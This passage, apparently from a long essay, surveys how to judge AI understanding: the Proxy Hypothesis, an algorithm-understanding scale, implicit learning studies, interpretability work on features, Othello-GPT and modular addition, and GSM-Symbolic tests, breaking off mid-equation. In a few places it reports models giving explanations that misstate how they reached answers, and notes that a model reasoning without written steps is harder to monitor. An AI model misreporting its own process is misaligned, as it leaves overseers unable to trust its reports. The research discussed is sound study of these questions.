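*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) starts from similar social needs but gives explanation a different role. People constantly have to decide whether to rely on a pilot, a doctor or a mechanic. They want such a person to have robust competence, a stable ability to succeed across many situations, including unfamiliar ones.

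Robust competence is hard to observe. Compiling someone's record takes work, and the record covers only a small, mostly routine part of what the person might face. A brittle skill can also produce the same record as a robust one. For example, two students may both get full marks in an exam even though only one could have answered a question it left out.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that people solve this problem by looking for something they can check more quickly. A person with a mental model of a subject, meaning an internal representation that preserves how the subject's parts depend on one another, is likely to cope with new cases. A novice driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid circulating through the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the circulation, so he can work out which repair will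 help. A customer can learn a good deal about whether someone has such a model by asking for the principle, posing a what-if question or describing a difficult case.

Queloz and Beckmann's Proxy Hypothesis is that the concept of understanding serves as an efficient stand-in for robust competence. It helps people decide whom to trust and learn from. They accept that the inference is fallible, since some people who understand a subject very well give terrible lectures.

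They then use the hypothesis to explain why human understanding so often consists of a few principles that people can state. A useful model must predict well and be small enough for a person to remember and use, but neither requirement calls for much elegance. People who want others to trust them, however, have to display their understanding quickly, and people who teach have to get it across in conversation. Both needs favour short, general principles. Johannes Kepler could cite three laws of planetary motion and teach them to a student, which nobody could do with the catalogue of observations that Tycho Brahe left him. People admire understanding in the form they can recognise, so learners also try to acquire it in that form.

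Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off mathematically. Let D be the data that someone wants to predict and M a model of it. L(M) is the length of the model's description in bits, and L(D | M) is the length of what is still left to record once the model has made its predictions. Better predictions leave less to record. The aim is to find the model that minimises

L(D | M) + λL(M)

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short formula takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 5,000 bits of error, while a large network takes 3,000 bits and leaves only 3,000. If λ is 1, the formula wins by 5,200 to 6,000. If λ is 0.1, the network wins by 3,300 to 5,020. The data are the same in both cases, and only the demand for simplicity has changed.

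### Opaque understanding

Queloz and Beckmann call understanding opaque when it predicts well but is too complex to communicate. They say it tends to develop when accurate prediction matters most and there is little pressure to demonstrate or teach. They place large climate models and today's neural networks in this category. They contrast it with elegant understanding, such as Isaac Newton's, which combines a simple model with accurate predictions.

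Their definition of understanding does not require articulation. On their account, a system understands a domain if it has a model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it predict and compress the relevant data. Opaque understanding therefore counts as understanding, and a system that cannot explain itself may still have it. Queloz and Beckmann say they invert Hannon's hypothesis. For them, looking for good explainers is one way to find people with robust competence, so explanation is evidence of understanding rather than part of it.

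People cannot quickly check an opaque system. They have to rely on a long record of its performance or examine its internal workings, and they can learn little from it even if they trust it. Queloz and Beckmann also hold that predictive success alone does not show what a system understands. The system may have learned shallow regularities in its training text, the deeper structure of the language, or the structure of what the text describes.

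Language models complicate the case for requiring an explanation because they explain things fluently whether or not the explanation is accurate. The training that makes their explanations readable acts on the text they produce, and need not simplify the internal states behind their predictions. A clear explanation may therefore misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

An AI system's explanation is also weaker evidence of understanding than a person's would be. Queloz and Beckmann say that explaining well, predicting, and handling hard and hypothetical cases indicate understanding because doing all of these consistently without a suitable mental model is difficult, "at least for human agents". A language model may just be repeating a textbook explanation, so most of the evidence has to come from its answers to unfamiliar follow-up questions.

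### A scale from running an algorithm to explaining it

Anyone who uses explanation as a test must specify how much explanation to require. Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose a five-level scale for understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3.

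| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Give the right answer in simple cases | Find GCD(24, 15) |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show each step | Find GCD(462, 948) with the working |
| 3. Representation | Write instructions that work for any input | Write a program for the GCD of any two integers |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the x below 55 for which GCD(55, x) takes the most steps |
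| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out the effect of changing the input or the algorithm | Say whether doubling the larger number always adds steps |

The last two examples require more than reciting the method. The answer at level 4 is 34, because 55 and 34 are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence. Until the last division, each number goes into the one before it only once, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible. The answer at level 5 is no, because GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions and GCD(6, 2) takes one.

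On Reid and Vempala's scale, stating the rule comes at level 3 and explanation begins at level 4. They class everything up to level 3 as shallow learning, since a fixed script could do it all. The scale thus separates stating a rule from saying why it works, though the word "articulation" covers both. It also puts reasoning about changes at the top, so it doesn't support the idea that explanation could replace tests in new conditions.

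They tried the scale on 34 students from algorithms courses, 10 doctoral students and 24 undergraduates. Each student got either Euclid's algorithm or the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the greatest flow a network can carry from one point to another. The students rated their own understanding and then answered five questions, one for each level, worth up to two points each. An explanation earned two-thirds of a point each for being correct, suiting its audience and conveying intuition.

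Reid and Vempala left out students who said that they did not understand the algorithm or who completed less than half of the questions. That left 10 doctoral students and 13 undergraduates. Average scores fell with each level. The doctoral students did significantly better on the last two questions, which were about explanation and change, but not on the first three, which included running and coding the algorithm. The sample is small, and a later question may be harder for reasons that have little to do with depth of understanding. Tiredness may also have lowered the later scores.

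Reid and Vempala's results for AI models are now dated, because much stronger models have replaced the ones they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students, who were significantly ahead only on the last question. All three models wrote nearly perfect code but did less well at working through an example, the reverse of the students' pattern. When the models were asked for a network on which Ford-Fulkerson would need exactly six rounds, none of them produced one. Six of nine students answered the same question by describing six parallel routes, and the other three did not try.

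The mismatch in the order of difficulty matters more than the old scores. If people usually find level 3 harder than level 2, a person's success at level 3 is good evidence that they would succeed at level 2. This doesn't hold for a system that can code more easily than it can calculate, so an examiner would have to test each level separately.

### When skill and speech come apart

People also have abilities they can't describe. Dienes gives the grammar of one's native language as an example in *The role of implicit and explicit knowledge in understanding mathematics*. Most English speakers would say "a little old house" rather than "an old little house", but few could state the rule.

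Arthur Reber began to study this kind of learning in the 1960s with artificial grammars. An artificial grammar is a small set of rules for producing strings of letters. In a made-up example, a string starts with T, continues with any number of S's, then has an X, and ends in S or VV. These rules allow TXS and TSSXVV but not TVXS. Reber asked people to memorise strings without telling them that the strings followed rules. He then told them that rules existed and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical.

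In artificial grammar experiments, most people sort 70–80% of the strings correctly, against 50% by guessing, according to Emory University. Yet participants can say little about the rules, and people who set out to find the rule generally do worse than people who only memorise. Reber concluded that participants had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar. If he was right, they had a rule and could apply it to new cases but could not state it, which is a direct counterexample to the view that understanding strictly requires stating the rule.

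Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, argued that the participants might not have learned the grammar at all, and might simply remember which pairs of letters they had seen. Judgements did not differ between people who studied only a list of the pairs and people who studied whole strings. People were also extremely poor, though better than chance, at rejecting strings made of permitted pairs in the wrong places. In the made-up grammar, for instance, someone who knew only the pairs could reject TVXS because TV never occurs, but would accept SXVV, which wrongly starts with S. In a third experiment, the pairs that people could consciously recognise were enough to account for their scores on a standard test. On this interpretation, the participants relied on a shortcut and could not state the rule because they had not learned it.

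Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, compared two ways of asking people what they knew. The rules people volunteered when asked to describe their knowledge were not enough to account for how well they sorted the strings, but their judgements about isolated parts of strings were. More specific questions therefore revealed knowledge that the participants had not volunteered. So failure to state a rule in reply to one open question is weak evidence that a person lacks the knowledge, and there is no obvious reason to treat it as stronger evidence about a machine.

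In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argue that people often give mistaken reasons for what they do. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured those on the right. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

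Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. If they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many soon found the solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. Most did not mention the hint when they described how the idea had come to them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with whatever theory seems plausible, and do not observe the process that produced it.

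This is strong evidence against treating explanations as faithful, but much weaker evidence against the articulation criterion. Maier's successful participants were wrong about where their idea came from, but they could presumably still explain why a swinging cord would come within reach. Someone checking whether they understood the solution would ask for that explanation. Hills and Hannon ask people to explain the subject, not to give an accurate account of how they thought of it.

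The physicist Richard Feynman describes the reverse failure in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). While teaching in Brazil, he gave students strips of polarising film and asked how they could find the direction in which the film polarised light. They did not know, even after he suggested looking at light reflected from the bay outside. But when he asked about Brewster's angle, they immediately recited that light reflected at that angle from a medium with a refractive index is completely polarised, and they correctly gave the direction. They had not realised that the water in the bay was such a medium. They saw the effect only after he told them to look at the bay through the film and turn it.

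Feynman's story is an anecdote without a count of students or a comparison group, but it shows clearly how someone can state a law correctly and be unable to use it. Hills and Hannon can accept this, since neither thinks reciting a correct explanation is enough for understanding. The students would lack Hills's fourth ability, because they could not conclude from the facts about the bay that its reflected light was polarised.

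### Articulation as a higher grade

Given the human evidence, it is hard to maintain that people understand only what they can put into words. Defenders of articulation can reply that it marks a higher grade of understanding rather than a minimum. Queloz and Beckmann defend a view of this kind against the objection that some of the deepest understanding is hard to state as principles. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, for example, judges each situation well without applying explicit rules. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a mental model can be tacit. A chess grandmaster's sense of position shows in her play even if she can't describe it, and a wise person's success in unfamiliar situations suggests that they have learned something general. People face social pressure to put such understanding into words, but the pressure is stronger in some subjects than in others, and understanding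 is easier to articulate in physics than in ethics.

This version also avoids Gilbert Ryle's regress, because it does not require anyone to consult a rule before acting intelligently.

Understanding that people can put into words may be better for them, as well as for those who learn from them. In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that explaining past events is crucial to people's ability to predict and intervene in future ones. But the artificial grammar experiments suggest that this is not always true, since people who looked for the rule generally did worse. Looking for an explanation may help most when the learner has a fair chance of finding one.

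Someone who accepts this reply can no longer deny that an AI system understands a rule merely because the system can't state it. The reply also leaves open how to rank a system that explains well against one that predicts better but can't explain. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to a wider range of data, with no fixed weighting among the three. They suggest that a theoretical physicist may have reason to set λ high and an ethnographer, who studies the particulars of a culture, to set it lower. Two people could therefore agree about everything an opaque system can do and still disagree about how deeply it understands, because they want different things from it.

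## The case for looking at the internal mechanism

Ned Block objected that Blockhead produces its sensible replies by the wrong kind of process. People who judge understanding by internal mechanism apply the same standard to every system. If a tester asks only about times in whole seconds, a well-filled LOOK-UP and a well-written EQUATION could give identical answers, but on this view only EQUATION would understand falling objects.

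A researcher who finds a mechanism can also use it to predict how the system will answer questions nobody has asked it. She can work out from the formula inside EQUATION that the program will give a sensible distance for 2.5 seconds and a wrong one on the Moon.

Nobody writes the formulas inside a language model, so researchers have to look for them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe this field, mechanistic interpretability, as reverse-engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), the philosophers behind the Proxy Hypothesis, draw on this work in another paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding. Conceptual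 understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and principled understanding connects many facts under one rule.

### Concepts

A text can mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, call it San Francisco's most famous landmark, or describe it in any of hundreds of languages. A model predicts the next word better if it treats all of these alike. Researchers at Anthropic found that such references produce a common internal state in Claude 3 Sonnet.

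Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the model represents what the feature stands for. The Golden Gate Bridge feature became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which suggests that it stands for the Golden Gate Bridge rather than for bridges or landmarks in general.

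A feature could be active when the bridge is mentioned and still have no effect on the model's output, so the researchers also changed the feature's activation. They fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally replies that it has none, but this time it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, and Beckmann and Queloz require this kind of causal effect for genuine representation.

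Robert Brandom would want more than a reliable response to one kind of thing, since his parrot has that too. Beckmann and Queloz answer that later parts of the network connect features to one another. When the feature for "cat" is active, for instance, the network can also activate the features for "mammal" and "furriness", and the parrot lacks links of this sort.

To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network with far more units than the layer under study. They train it to reproduce the layer's activations while keeping nearly all its own units at zero. Many of the units that remain active match something a person can name.

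However, a feature with a plausible name is weak evidence on its own. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard statistical methods found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods, including some causal analyses, likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The bridge experiment is harder to dismiss, because turning up one direction inside a random network could not make it talk fluently about a bridge.

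### Facts, and how causal tracing locates them

In Beckmann and Queloz's second tier, the model also represents contingent facts about the world, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token separately. An MLP can store a fact in its weights, so that activity along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction produces activity along the "in San Francisco" direction.

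Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find out where in a network this happens. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, uses the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has four steps:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the sentence, saves all its internal states and notes the probability of "Seattle".
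2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, she adds the same noise but puts back one state from the clean run, at one layer and one token. The rest of the computation continues from there, and she notes the probability again.
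4. She repeats the restored run for every layer and token, and the whole procedure for many sentences.

The effect of a state is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect, P(clean) − P(corrupted), is the whole drop in probability to be explained. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. The indirect effect is then 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 and the total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so restoring this one state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

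Meng and colleagues applied the method to about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL. The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points, and the best single state recovered 8.7 of those points. That state was in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name. MLPs in the middle layers contributed most at that token, so the researchers edited the weights of one such MLP and got the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

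Peter Hase and colleagues cast doubt on this apparent success in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which directly tested the link between tracing and editing. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layer it points to. They found that some layers were better to edit than others, but the tracing result for a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best for it. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

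The two results are compatible, because restoring a state shows that information about the Space Needle passes through it, and an editor can overwrite that information before or after that point. But Hase's finding undermines the inference that if a state matters to the answer, the model keeps the fact there. Causal tracing also doesn't show in what form the model holds the fact, which someone interested in understanding would most like to know.

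Researchers have since changed how they trace causes. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that results can depend on how the input is corrupted and how success is measured. They recommended replacing the subject with another real one, such as a different landmark, instead of adding random noise, which can put a model into states that no ordinary text produces. Circuit tracing goes further and follows the connections among many features. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains that this method replaces parts of the model with simpler parts that imitate their inputs and outputs using far fewer activations. The result is easier to read, but its reliability depends on how closely the simpler parts imitate the originals.

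Some of the newest methods translate a model's states into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. Researchers can use both tools to see what a model may be representing, but they still have to intervene to learn whether the model uses it.

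### Othello, taxis and orbits

Unlike facts about landmarks, which hardly change, an Othello board changes with every move. Players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns a given square now.

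Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening they had removed from the training data. Removing that opening excluded about a quarter of all possible games. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as their main example of a model that keeps track of the state of a world.

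Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict a fact, such as whether square E5 is black, from the activations alone. A linear probe computes a score w · x + b, where x is the list of activations and w and b are learned, and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. Linear probes did badly. More complex probes made errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, but a sceptic could object that a complex probe might be working out the board itself from tangled information.

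Nanda and colleagues addressed this doubt by training linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes were almost perfect, which showed that the network stored the board in a simple form, but as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams then changed the ownership of a disc on the stored board, and the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of the board.

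Near the end of a game, however, the network seemed to rely less on its board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules of thumb are enough once few squares are left.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a much less favourable result with street maps. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns and could find routes between pairs of places they had not seen together. A probe also recovered the current intersection from the activations over 90% of the time. By the usual standards, the models had learned the map.

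Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' answers were consistent with a single map. If two routes end at the same intersection, the model should allow the same turns afterwards, and if they end at different intersections, it should be able to tell them apart. Models trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the streets that such a model's routes implied, the map contained impossible roads, including some that would have to pass over others. Forcing detours on about 1% of turns cut the success rate from nearly 100% to roughly two-thirds.

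Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from the model's outputs, although it is sometimes cited as a discovery about the inside of the model. Well-chosen questions revealed the problem, even though the probe, an internal method, had given a favourable result.

Models trained on random wandering through the streets did far better than those trained on efficient routes. Similarly, in Othello, a model trained on random legal games passed the consistency tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Beckmann and Queloz view the championship model more favourably, because its choices depended on discs all over the board, as an expert's would. But a model can be sensitive to the whole board because good players are, and still be poor at recognising which positions are the same.

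In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it briefly to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had already learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces well, but this one predicted them badly. A program that searched for a formula to fit its predictions found a nonsensical law, which changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

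The researchers concluded that the model had learned piecemeal rules for continuing orbits. That fits the evidence, but Kepler's laws describe a planet's path without involving forces, so the experiment is stronger evidence against an understanding of gravity than against an understanding of orbits. The test also measures what a model learns most readily with extra training, so it may miss structure that the model has but doesn't use.

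### A network that learns to add

The clearest evidence for the third tier, principled understanding, comes from a network that does only modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, where 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. The training data included only some of the 12,769 possible sums and no information about what the symbols meant.

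The network soon got every sum in its training data right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as one would expect if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. It happened consistently only when the training also penalised large weights, so that a compact method incurred a smaller penalty than a big table.

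The researchers then worked out what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number between 1 and 112 that sets how fast the numbers go round. The position of a number a is then given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the network combines the two numbers a and b with standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

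sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the point reached by turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b. The network next scores every possible answer c by turning back through the angle for c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network gives the answer with the highest score, which is always the right one. A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. The angle here is 2πk(a + b − c)/113, so the score is 1 only if 113 divides k(a + b − c). Because 113 is prime and larger than k, it must divide a + b − c. The only c from 0 to 112 that meets this condition is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

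With k = 1, however, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, which score 0.998. For other values of k, different wrong answers come equally close, so adding the scores for several values separates the right answer from the rest. The table shows this for 55 + 71, using two values of k chosen for illustration.

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 11 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
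| 13 (right answer) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.819 | 1.817 |
| 23 | 0.849 | 0.986 | 1.835 |
| 54 | −0.651 | 0.998 | 0.347 |

Using both values makes the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one about a hundred times as large as using either alone. The trained network combined five values.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by disabling parts of the network at different points in training. They disabled the circuit, the group of parts that carries out the trigonometry, to measure the network's accuracy from memorised answers alone, then disabled everything else to measure its accuracy with only the circuit. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally discarded what it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen sums became nearly perfect only in this last stage.

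For part of its training, then, the network contained a general method for modular addition and still failed most new sums. Judged by success in new conditions, it would have shown no understanding during that time. Someone who looked only for the right mechanism might have credited it with some understanding. That seems too generous, for the same reason that most people hesitate to say that the person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it understands the law. A defender of the mechanism criterion can avoid this verdict by requiring the mechanism to control the answers, which fits Beckmann and Queloz's condition that a representation must play a causal role.

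Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It unifies thousands of facts under one true principle that extends to new cases. Its understanding is narrow, however, because it cannot switch to a clock with 114 hours.

Beckmann and Queloz call an ability that training has fixed in this way crystallised. They contrast it with fluid understanding, which means finding a new principle while working on a problem. In 2025 they wrote that fluid understanding was usually harder for language models. The leading models' ARC scores have since made that claim out of date as a description of performance, but the scores don't show what kind of mechanism finds the rules.

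Researchers have also found circuits in large models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, computes how close it is to the end of a line of text by rotating internal representations of the character count.

### Many mechanisms at once

The adding network has one task and a penalty on large weights, while a large language model has room for many methods and little pressure to discard any of them. Beckmann and Queloz call the resulting combination of methods a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of sports in general, while a separate pathway links the name to basketball. Claude also adds ordinary numbers by combining several partial methods, though it describes the schoolbook method when asked how it did so. Even Othello-GPT uses rules of thumb alongside its internal representation of the board, such as favouring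 edge squares late in the game.

Other mechanisms in a model can override a good one. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms respond to whether the sentences are plausible. Models are therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than a sensible argument about fruit, although Beckmann and Queloz count both as valid.

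Jack Merullo and colleagues provide broader evidence of the mix. They separated the weights that matter across many kinds of input from those that matter only in particular cases. Removing the second group reduced word-for-word recitation and factual recall but largely spared logical reasoning.

The mechanism criterion is harder to apply when a model has both the right circuit and shortcuts. A researcher who finds the right circuit must still show that the model used it to produce the answer in question. People also use shortcuts, and Beckmann and Queloz do not think that this mix rules out understanding. They do think it weakens the case for trust, because people can override a rule of thumb in favour of a principle, while language models seem to have little central control over which mechanism they use.

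### What behaviour can show about process

Beckmann and Queloz say that we cannot tell from even broad success whether a model relies on a unifying principle or on many rules of thumb. Konigsberg (2026) develops this point into a general argument in *Beyond Behavior*. Let M(o) be the set of all mechanisms that could produce an output o. For a correct answer, the set includes reasoning, memorisation, shortcuts and perhaps processes that nobody has described. An examiner who sees only o doesn't know which mechanism produced it, and not all of them should count as understanding.

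Konigsberg traces the neglect of this problem to the Turing test. Alan Turing defended the test by arguing that we can't inspect other people's minds either. Konigsberg replies that with people we have much more to go on than their words, including a nervous system and a childhood similar to our own, while with a machine we have only its words.

Konigsberg thinks AI research should move beyond studying only behaviour, as psychology did. He cites an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Each extra 60 degrees of rotation added about a second to the response time. This steady increase suggests that people rotate one object in their minds until it matches the other. A record of right and wrong answers would not have shown this.

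But response times are behaviour, and so are the effects of rewording a problem or adding an irrelevant sentence, which Konigsberg also counts as evidence about process. His argument is strong against inferring understanding from a benchmark score, but much weaker against behavioural evidence in general. Each further test leaves only the mechanisms that could have produced all the results so far, and a well-chosen test removes a whole class of them. Konigsberg suggests comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content, because a system that memorises and one that reasons should fail on different problems.

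Behavioural tests can never narrow the possible mechanisms to one, because some version of Blockhead, Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up its replies in a stored table, would always pass them. However, some theorems connect robust enough success with having learned a causal model.

Friedman and Duede, by contrast, argue that researchers need behavioural evidence to interpret internal findings. They write about belief, desire and intention, and are not responding to Konigsberg, but their argument also applies to understanding. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, it may have detected the model's representation of truth or its representation of what experts widely believe, because the same statements usually fit both. One probe trained on affirmative statements failed when researchers added "not" to the statements.

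Even a reliable probe for truth would not show that the model believes anything. Friedman and Duede contrast belief with acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. To tell the difference, one has to watch what the lawyer does outside court and see whether the attitude changes with the setting and the stakes.

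Electric fish sense objects through an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's nervous system by applying signals across the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that broad signals come from other fish and that prey produces narrow ones. They then used narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments could not have revealed. Similarly, in the Othello research, linear probes worked only after researchers took into account whose turn it was.

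Friedman and Duede's objection is strongest against probes and weaker against the Othello interventions, where the researchers altered the stored board and then checked which moves the model made. Behavioural evidence and evidence about the mechanism also support different conclusions. Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee good behaviour in another. But anyone who has followed the trigonometry of the adding network knows why it should get all 12,769 sums right, including any that nobody has tried.

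### How much of a model anyone can explain

No one has such an account of a whole language model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, and that the team has moved towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

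Lindsey also explains why internal evidence is becoming more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of how it reaches its answers.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value, as Smith, Neel Nanda and six others describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Others still defend the larger aim, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to what the network does.

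Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is even more optimistic. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, so they use sparse autoencoders to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the early evidence and that people can now understand most individual units even in very large models. One famous unit in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata thinks it was detecting a V shape they share. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, relays two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

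Cammarata could be right about the units and Hilton about the whole network, because researchers can know what each unit responds to without knowing how billions of connections produce an answer. For now, they can use the mechanism criterion to judge a leading model only on the particular tasks whose circuits they have traced. For everything else the model does, nobody yet has the evidence the criterion requires.

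## How models perform when problems are restated or rules are changed

Researchers have traced very few circuits in leading models, so most evidence about what these models understand comes from changing a task and counting the right answers. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. People still cite them in arguments about current AI, although much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

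### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The problems are public, so a model may have been trained on them. To make new versions, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They restricted what could fill the blanks, for instance by requiring the answer to be a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions. Each new question can be solved by the same method as its original.

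Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 50 sets of questions, each with one version of every template, and found that a model's score varied between sets. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. The researchers suspected that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

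The drops could partly be noise, since each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. A model that would get 80% right in the long run has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, on a test of that length. It could easily score 84% one day and 76% the next. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with open weights. For each model they estimated the equation

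log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + u

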